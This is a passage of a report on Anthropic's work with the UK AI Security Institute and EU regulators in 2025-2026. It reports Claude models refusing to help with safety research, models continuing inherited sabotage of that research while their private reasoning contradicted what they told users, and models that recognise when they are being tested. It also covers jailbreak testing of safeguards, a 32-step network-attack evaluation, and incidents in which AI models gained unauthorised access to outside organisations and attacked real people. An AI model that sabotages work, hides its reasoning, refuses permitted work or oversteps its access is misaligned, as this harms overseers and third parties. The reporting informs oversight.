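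Anthropic may have signed to gain an advantage over rivals, but there is little direct evidence of this. Complying with rules that resemble its existing practice would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Anthropic welcomed the Code as a baseline for the industry, which is consistent with this motive but equally consistent with wanting other companies to be careful. Its closest competitors signed as well, so any advantage over them was small. The safety chapter also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, so it would do little to keep newcomers out.

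Anthropic clearly had European sales in mind, since part of its statement about safety rules was about customers and economic forecasts. The trade publication PPC Land concluded that Anthropic wanted to maintain its access to the European market. It did not need to sign for that, because non-signatories can sell in the EU if they comply with the Act. Signing offered a better chance of launching new models without long arguments with the regulator. OpenAI was more open about the commercial side, calling EU countries some of its top markets and announcing a European expansion alongside its commitment to the Code. Anthropic gave no figures for its European business, and there is no public evidence that signing won it a customer.

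## 2025 to June 2026: British testing of Claude goes deeper

In 2024 AISI had a Claude model for a short period before launch, ran its tests and passed on the findings. By 2025 its staff and Anthropic's engineers were in daily contact at critical moments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of this work with AISI and its American counterpart. The work, which remained voluntary, began as consultation and grew into continuing access to models at several stages of development.

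### What Anthropic opened to the testers

The work centred on Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Anthropic runs alongside Claude to catch jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of it, some of them on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before Anthropic released those models. Anthropic gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet put into use;
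- versions of the model ranging from wholly unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones;
- internal documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact rules on what to block;
- the classifiers' live scores, so that testers could see how each attempt had registered.

This was much of what AISI had asked for in 2024, including regular technical discussions and "helpful-only" versions without refusals. Anthropic did not mention fine-tuning, which AISI had also wanted. AISI's researchers also do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

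Anthropic said the testers found a range of weaknesses in its safeguards before and after release. It fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on when it published its account. One fix involved redesigning the structure of the safeguards. Anthropic also said the two institutes had usefully challenged its evidence and its plans for monitoring and rapid response.

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic supplied in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that were not public. AISI said its work was meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. Neither side said how many weaknesses there were, how serious they were, or which institute found them, and AISI did not report whether the repairs held. The account is good evidence that the testing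 was useful to Anthropic, but weaker evidence of how safe Claude was afterwards.

### From what a model can do to what it does

AISI's early tests mostly measured ability, such as whether Claude could break into a practice computer. In 2025 AISI began testing whether Claude would misbehave given the chance. That is harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that Anthropic, AISI and the research group Apollo Research had all found Sonnet 4.5 markedly more aware of being tested than earlier models.

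AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers tests of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. The tests simulated an AI company that uses its own model as a research assistant, a setting AISI thought both likely and dangerous. Such a model could weaken the safety of its successors, for instance by hiding a bug in a monitoring tool. To make the setting convincing, AISI extended Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, and compared the simulations with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

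AISI's simulations were only partly convincing. The models could not reliably tell simulated ordinary work from real work, but they could still identify the safety research scenarios as tests if asked. No model sabotaged the research, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with it. Refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because it is open, but it still means a company can't rely on the model for safety research.

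AISI published the full study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the following April. It also covered GPT-5, from Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI. Anthropic gave AISI the full reasoning text of the Claude models, the working that a model writes out before it answers. AISI did not have the full reasoning text for GPT-5.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

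On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not offer the model to the public. In Anthropic's own tests, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It also solved all 35 challenges in a public hacking set on each of ten tries. In the American institute's 2024 tests, Claude had solved about a third of a similar set.

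Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes them as organisations that maintain important software infrastructure and were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. It monitored the partners' use for abuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

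Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. Outsiders had reason to be curious about why the company chose it, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, and almost nobody outside the programme could check the claim.

According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its results, which came out six days after the announcement. AISI had no product to sell, and *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that it had also run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with earlier ones.

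### The 32-step attack

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. To test this, AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with several machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model started with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, and could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

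Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with more money would probably have got further. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so AISI drew no conclusion about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

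The networks were easier than most real targets because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn took this as a sign that the truth of Anthropic's claims had not yet been settled. That is right about well-defended systems, but many organisations have poor security, and for them the result was already worrying.

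AISI also did not directly test Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model, which was that it could find unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI's test networks contained familiar weaknesses, such as outdated programs and reused passwords, and it listed tests of flaw-finding on real systems as future work. AISI did confirm that the model was an unusually good hacker, which made Anthropic's claim more believable.

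### A month later

AISI then received a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* dates the new results to about a month after the launch. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

| Model | Date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
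|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never completed | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never completed |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 6 of 10 | Never completed |

With only ten attempts each, a gap at least as wide as three successes against six would occur by chance about 37% of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of AI cyber capability without a new release. Pre-launch tests therefore go out of date quickly, and AISI can keep up only if Anthropic continues to supply new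 versions.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, did as well on The Last Ones as Mythos Preview had at first. Ordinary users would still have to get past its safeguards, but Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview seems to have given defenders a lead of only weeks.

AISI was also running out of hard tasks. It measures models by the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, based on how long those tasks would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks could no longer show the model's limits. Each would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had limited the model to a fortieth of the tokens it allowed on the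 simulated networks.

### Would Claude sabotage safety research?

AISI also repeated its sabotage tests on early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for comparison. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model worked alone on a research task inside an AI company. The scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the research threatened the model's continued operation. Another AI model searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed what it flagged.

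None of the four models spontaneously sabotaged research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, so Anthropic seems to have largely fixed the previous autumn's problem with refusals.

A new test gave less reassuring results. AISI had a separate model write realistic records of a sabotage attempt, then cut them off at various points and presented them to Claude as its own work so far. Claude could then expose and correct the sabotage or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. An even earlier version of Mythos Preview had done so in 12%.

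Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing, and AISI did not know why. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its private reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic said it was disappointed but thought the weakness was fairly narrow. That view has some merit, because a model that never starts to sabotage its work would not normally have any sabotage to continue. AISI answered that when several models work on the same research, one could inherit a task that another had already corrupted. It also thought a model willing to continue sabotage might be more willing to begin it elsewhere, but it had no evidence either way.

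The clean result is also hard to interpret, because all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that behaviour in tests is therefore a weaker basis for policy than many current rules assume. AISI also urged caution. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any single percentage, since all four faced the same scenarios and could recognise them.

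### Mythos 5 in June

On 9 June Anthropic released its most capable model yet in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes AISI's findings. AISI found Mythos 5 about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Its testers got partly past Fable 5's hacking safeguards within hours, but by the model's release they had not got it to help reliably with long attacks. In new sabotage tests, Mythos 5 never started sabotage but continued sabotage already under way in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. AISI also judged that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models.

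The 2% is not comparable with April's 7%, because AISI had changed its methods to make the scenarios more realistic and now used the released version of Mythos Preview. Only figures in the same column of this table are comparable.

| Model | Continued sabotage, April tests | Continued sabotage, June tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
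| Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | Not tested | 14% |

### Who chose the tests

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was helping Anthropic build its safeguards, developing research methods with it and judging its models. AISI had earlier argued that outside testers earn trust by having no conflict of interest, including in their choice of which risks to examine. It was fairly independent in that choice. Anthropic wrote in both system cards that its outside testers worked "at their discretion", and the sabotage tests support this, since a company choosing its own tests would be unlikely to pick them.

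Anthropic, however, decided which version of Claude AISI received, when, and with which tools. In June AISI described its time with Fable 5's safeguards as "a compressed testing window". AISI also tried to find out whether Mythos 5 would cheat when given impossible tasks, but gave up on a firm answer, partly for lack of time.

AISI's methods also depended on Anthropic. It built its first sabotage tests on Petri, Anthropic's software, which Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, has since taken over. The more realistic scenarios of June came from joint research with Anthropic and others, and they require access that Anthropic does not offer the public. Without Anthropic's cooperation, AISI would lose one of its better ways of keeping Claude from detecting a test.

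### Who published, and who could edit

AISI published its April findings on its own website, where Anthropic could not change them. It does not appear to have said publicly what right, if any, Anthropic has to see such reports first or ask for cuts. A company can reasonably ask to check for trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether any such check is limited to these.

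In April Anthropic published the results in a system card without naming the tester. AISI probably drafted the passage, because the figures on sabotage match its own and the passage has British spellings such as "behaviour" in an American document. On its website AISI wrote of models that "sabotage" research, while the card uses "compromise", and it isn't clear who preferred the milder word.

In June Anthropic named AISI and set its conclusions apart as quotations. Two days later it changed the card to American spelling, apparently including AISI's passages, but there is no sign that it altered their substance. Anthropic printed AISI's warning about monitoring and then disagreed with it, because its own tests had found Mythos 5 about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. It attributed the difference to the tasks and monitoring systems each side had used, and AISI had itself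 warned that it had not tested the monitoring Anthropic actually uses. This open disagreement is better evidence of AISI's independence than agreement would have been, even though Anthropic had the last word.

The Star reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. AISI published a report on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities but does not appear to have published one on its abilities in biology or chemistry. The security reasons for not publishing are the same as in 2024, and the public has to rely on Anthropic's own assessment.

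### Money and people

AISI and Anthropic also support some of the same research. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic would supply computing for it. By 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants, according to AISI. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined Anthropic as backers, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

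This is a modest conflict of interest. The grants support other researchers' projects, and the government funds AISI itself, so Anthropic is not paying the institute that tests its models. Having many backers also limits each one's influence. Still, AISI has a reason to keep Anthropic as a donor, besides needing the company's models.

Personal ties may matter more. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He removed the most obvious conflict of interest by selling his stake after joining the institute, and missed what has since become a very large gain. The staff are a more difficult case. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year below senior level, and many of its staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". When they leave, the companies that AISI tests are among their most likely next employers.

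### Whether a finding changed a release

AISI's work changed Anthropic's safeguards, some of them before launch. There is no public case in which it changed whether or when Anthropic released a model.

Anthropic attributed the restriction on Mythos Preview to its own discoveries. It said that it had taken outside results into account in its overall risk assessment, but did not say that they had changed anything. AISI's result may have contributed to the fall in continued sabotage from 12% to 7% between two versions, but Anthropic did not say whether it had. The company was adjusting the model's training at the time in response to reckless behaviour it had seen in-house.

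Fable 5 is a clearer example, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic said it expected the hacking safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's testers got the model to answer individual hacking questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack. They were still working on longer attacks when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

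Anthropic had arguments for releasing the model. AISI had not achieved the most dangerous result, reliable help with a complete attack. In a public contest on similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts had produced two narrow successes and no general method. Anthropic also planned to fix weaknesses as they were found. But the contest is less reassuring given what AISI's specialists achieved in a few days, and Anthropic released the model without knowing how much further they would get.

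## August 2025 to September 2026: the Code in practice and the EU's wait for Mythos

Anthropic's main public response to the Code is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, four months after the Act's duties began to apply. Anthropic said the framework was how it complied with a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and "other regulatory requirements", but did not name the EU. Two months later, it announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that announcement, which MarketNews reposted, Anthropic listed the EU's Code alongside SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as rules it addressed through the framework and other public documents.

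The framework sets out capability tiers for each kind of risk, with matching safeguards. It also covers how Anthropic protects its models' weights and responds to safety incidents. In December the company listed three of the Code's four mandatory risks but not harmful manipulation, which it had added to its description by July 2026. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so the EU Code is the most likely reason for the addition. The addition also suggests that the first public version fell short of the Code on this point, though Anthropic may have covered manipulation in documents it sent to the AI Office.

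Anthropic now keeps legal compliance separate from its voluntary policy. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, while the compliance framework also covers cyber-attacks and manipulation. Anthropic can therefore revise its own policy without changing what it has told regulators. When it endorsed SB 53, the company argued that a legal duty stops developers from quietly dropping their commitments as competition grows, and the same argument applies to the Act. However, because the two documents have different thresholds, the same model may be assessed differently under each.

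### What Anthropic publishes and what it sends to Brussels

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new family of models. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which explains why it thinks it can continue to develop and release its models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive these reports, and outside reviewers can examine them.

Anthropic also publishes its full compliance framework, mainly because California's SB 53 requires large developers to do so. The Code requires them to publish a summary at most.

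The AI Office should also receive Anthropic's notices about new models, its Model Reports and any reports of serious incidents. A Model Report probably repeats much of the system card and the Risk Report, and adds sample test results and development plans that Anthropic can keep from the public. Neither side has published a list of what Anthropic has sent, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadlines. The AI Office could still check later, because the Future of Life Institute says signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years.

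Anthropic says outside testers reach its models through a programming interface, with settings that prevent the company from storing their work "when eligible". This broadly fits the Code's rule against keeping testers' data without permission. But according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code also gives examples of deeper access that an ordinary programming interface doesn't provide, such as access to a model's gradients, which show how changes to its internal numbers would affect its output. Anthropic may make special arrangements for some testers, as it did for AISI's work on safeguards.

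The Code also requires protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff, but describes it as a way to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who thought the company was breaking the Code could use one of its two other channels for safety concerns, though perhaps not anonymously.

### What outside reviewers found

No outside body appears to have published an audit of Anthropic's compliance with the Code. The closest substitutes are reviews of what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

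*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores were low across the group. The reviewers, from the non-profit SaferAI, said this might be natural in a young field, since they were comparing AI with industries that have managed risks for decades. Their more serious criticism was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

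That criticism matters because the AI Office judges a signatory of the Code largely by whether it follows its own framework, and breaches are hard to detect when a framework contains few precise commitments. But the review does not show that Anthropic broke the Code, and the AI Office may have fuller documents than SaferAI did.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the policies of eight developers with the Code's measures on risk governance. For Anthropic it used Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the new framework made outdated as a guide to compliance within weeks. The institute also included Meta and Chinese developers that had not signed the Code, so its study compared developers' practices rather than checking whether signatories complied.

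The European Commission said that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the Code and were implementing it. It also said that the AI Office had held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The talks suggest that officials saw room for improvement, but the Commission did not grade individual companies.

### A second code, on marking AI-generated content

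In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had signed another voluntary EU code, covering the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Under the code, Anthropic embeds an invisible watermark in Claude's text and attaches a signed record of origin to supported image files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, new Claude models launched in the EU carry the marks from the start, and Anthropic is updating older ones.

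Anthropic said that a detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed the content, and heavy editing can remove the watermark from text. Anthropic applied the change to users everywhere, so a European rule affected users well beyond Europe. Meta signed this code too, a year after it refused to sign the one on general-purpose models.

### The AI Office's first formal requests

The AI Office could use its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was likely to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the informal dialogues would continue, and the Office might turn to its formal powers where the dialogues did not resolve its concerns.

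About three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considered an understatement. A legal round-up on Mondaq (2026) reported that the requests went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Office asked how each company tested its models for cybersecurity risks and which safeguards kept the models from taking unapproved actions.

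Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed in October that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report, said the Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen was probably referring to the August requests, though the Office may have sent more afterwards.

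*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers also disputed whether the Act covered the incidents at all. A company could argue that the Act regulates models on the EU market, whereas these models misbehaved in its own tests. The AI Office has a reasonable answer in Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. No court has ruled on the point.

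*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Office was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the proceedings to open in December, or possibly in January. No public order or fine against Anthropic had followed by 6 December, but the requests changed the relationship because the Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading information.

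### April 2026: AISI had Mythos Preview and the EU did not

The EU's difficulties over Mythos began before it had any of these powers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, AISI already had the model and was about to publish results from testing its hacking ability. Anthropic also gave the model to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Neither the AI Office nor ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the model.

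In the Commission's first public statements, its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials were "reaching out" to Anthropic and had received "certain information", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. On 17 April he confirmed that the two sides were discussing Anthropic's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU.

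EU officials could only ask for access to Mythos, because the AI Office could not yet compel companies, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained. Anthropic had signed the Code nine months earlier, but the Code did not entitle officials to use a model.

### Whether a withheld model triggers the Code

Regnier also claimed that Anthropic's commitment to the Code obliged it to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, Reuters).

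Article 55 of the Act gives this claim some support because it mentions risks from development. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also describes evaluation as integral to a model's whole lifecycle, so a company that waits until launch to consider risk is not following it. A serious problem for the claim is that the Act covers models placed on the EU market, which means supplied there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. If Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of the EU, it could argue that most of the duties did not yet apply to that model.

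Supplying a model to even a few business users in the EU can count as placing it on the market, so the fact that the Glasswing programme was free and limited would not have settled whether Anthropic had done so. But the Commission itself had said the model was not yet available in the EU, which weakened any argument that Anthropic had already placed it on the market there.

The likely position differs from duty to duty.

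| Duty | Model withheld from the EU | Model on the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the Commission that the model passes the computing threshold | Probably, at least if the company plans to sell it in the EU | Yes |
| Take the model into account in the company's safety framework | Yes, under the Code | Yes |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Disputed | Yes |
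| Let the AI Office evaluate the model if it formally requires this | Doubtful | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

Regnier's limited claim is therefore defensible. A signatory should assess the dangers of a powerful model before deciding where to sell it, and a cyber-attack carried out with a model available only in America could harm people in Europe. But the duty to assess risks does not require a signatory to hand over the model, and Regnier did not say that it did.

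The Code may even have supported Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. A legal analysis on Mondaq noted that the guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access, vetted users and monitoring for misuse, and concluded that Anthropic appeared to be doing exactly this with Mythos. On that view, Anthropic was following the Code by keeping the model from most people, including most Europeans. The Commission had little basis for objecting to the restriction itself. It had a stronger case for objecting to Anthropic's choice of who got access, since dozens of organisations had the model and the EU's own cybersecurity agency did not.

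### How the June release changed the legal position

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards, so once Fable 5 was on sale in the EU, Anthropic could no longer treat the underlying model as one it had kept off the market there.

Anthropic therefore had to send the AI Office a Model Report by 9 June, or by 30 June if it sent an interim version first. The report was meant to cover what the model could do with few safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have confirmed publicly that the report arrived. If it did, the AI Office had a detailed account of the model behind Mythos 5 more than two months before ENISA could use it.

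The release also strengthened the EU's case for access. The Code requires Anthropic to give independent evaluators free access after a release, and ENISA could have offered to be one of them. But ENISA had no right to access, because Anthropic chooses the evaluators and could argue that it had met the requirement with others.

### The American order

Anthropic had agreed by then to give ENISA access. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), drawing on news agencies, reported in September that the company had promised this three months earlier, close to the release of Mythos 5.

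Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for all customers. Americans also lost access at first, probably because a rule based on nationality is hard to apply quickly. A company may know which country a customer connects from but not the nationality of everyone who uses the account.

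An export control restricts who may receive technology that could help a hostile state or group. The most likely reason for this one was the model's hacking ability, which had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. The same concern could explain why the order covered Fable 5, since AISI's testers had already partly bypassed its safeguards.

The order did not affect every version of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers kept Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, the latter a specialist in industrial security. The same article described ENISA as cut off. But the Commission announced ENISA's access as new in September, so the agency had probably lost access that Anthropic had promised but not yet provided.

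AISI had found the older model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so the organisations that kept it still had a very capable tool. But European defenders lost both new models, even the public version with stronger safeguards.

The Commission responded on 14 June by warning that American export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It had little leverage. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model on the European market but not require a company to supply one, and Anthropic could not lawfully ignore its own government. Fining Anthropic for obeying an American order would not have brought the model back.

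The US government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic gradually restored access. The French trade site BDM, in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), recalled that the episode had revived a European debate about dependence on American AI and the risk of a "kill switch" across the Atlantic. The phrase fairly describes what happened in June, when a government that Europeans do not elect switched off two products they were using, with a few days' notice at most.

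### Why the EU waited five months

ENISA received Mythos 5 on or shortly before 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 93 days after it released Mythos 5. The American order accounts for only part of that wait.

For the first nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, no public American order blocked access to Mythos. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so it favoured organisations that maintain important software, whereas ENISA mostly advises other bodies. AISI does not maintain such software either, but it had tested Claude for two years and helped build the company's safeguards. This gave Anthropic a practical reason to involve AISI that it did not yet have for ENISA.

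Security may also have been a consideration. Each additional user of a dangerous model gives attackers another place where they could steal access, and vetting a new partner takes time. These are sensible reasons for a short delay, but less convincing ones for making a public cybersecurity agency wait behind more than 40 other organisations.

The order is enough to explain ENISA's wait from 12 June until the order ended. Anthropic then had to restore access for a large number of customers, which could explain some further delay. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have explained publicly why ENISA had to wait until September. BDM reported that the discussions about access began in June, although its headline referred to five months of negotiations. Both can be true if the two sides discussed Mythos in general from April and ENISA's use of it from June.

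### What ENISA received in September

Regnier said on 10 September that, "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic", ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express published his statement in an AFP report, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) stressed that selected partners had been using the model for three months.

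On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which was better than Mythos 5 at cybersecurity and biology, and reserved it for verified organisations. ENISA was not among them, so its findings would cover Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already improved on in cybersecurity, ENISA's main concern.

ENISA received access to Mythos 5 to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). Nieuws.nl added that ENISA would test how well the model finds vulnerabilities. ENISA also had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so it could compare the two companies' products on the same tasks.

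The terms of access are not public, so it is unclear whether ENISA may run Mythos 5 on the live systems of EU institutions, share results with national agencies or publish its findings. The access would be more useful if ENISA could scan and repair real systems, rather than only run exercises to learn what attackers may soon be able to do.

BDM wrongly described the testing as part of Article 55 of the AI Act, which it said lets regulators directly examine models with systemic risk. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, and ENISA has no power to demand a model, so Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement without breaking the Act.

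The AI Office does not appear to have its own access to Mythos. Regnier mentioned only ENISA in the statement, and none of the reported August requests was for a model. The Office could now require access, and a worrying result from ENISA might give it grounds to do so.

### What the signature was worth

Anthropic's signature on the Code did little to get the EU access to Mythos. OpenAI had also signed the Code, and it gave ENISA its latest models earlier. Months before ENISA received a Mythos model, AISI had tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, although it had no code for Anthropic to sign. In each case, access depended on what the company was willing to provide and, in June, on what the US government allowed.

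The signature was more useful for getting information. Regnier could cite it as a public commitment in April, when the Commission had no power to enforce anything, and Anthropic provided some information. By signing, Anthropic also committed to making a written case for the safety of Fable 5, which the AI Office could compare with the system card and what happened later. Even this advantage over a non-signatory was smaller than it looks, because the Act would have required much the same information from Anthropic without the Code.

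The EU may have expected too much of the Code, which was meant to make companies manage their own risks and explain how they did it, not to supply the EU with models. The Code gave ENISA no role, and the power to demand a model came from the Act. By the time the Commission could compel access, Anthropic had promised it to ENISA voluntarily.

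## July to November 2026: a testing incident, a withheld model and restored British access

While ENISA waited for Mythos 5, AISI was testing the model with its hacking safeguards switched off. In late July 2026, during one test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the exercise. Five weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, without giving it to AISI first. There is no public evidence that the incident led to that decision, and American officials later gave a different reason for keeping new models from British testers.

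### The July incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs by seven models in a routine hacking test on two simulated networks. AISI had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, which it can do as a trusted tester.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that a model had been acting against real people and organisations, and they stopped every run within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July and had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

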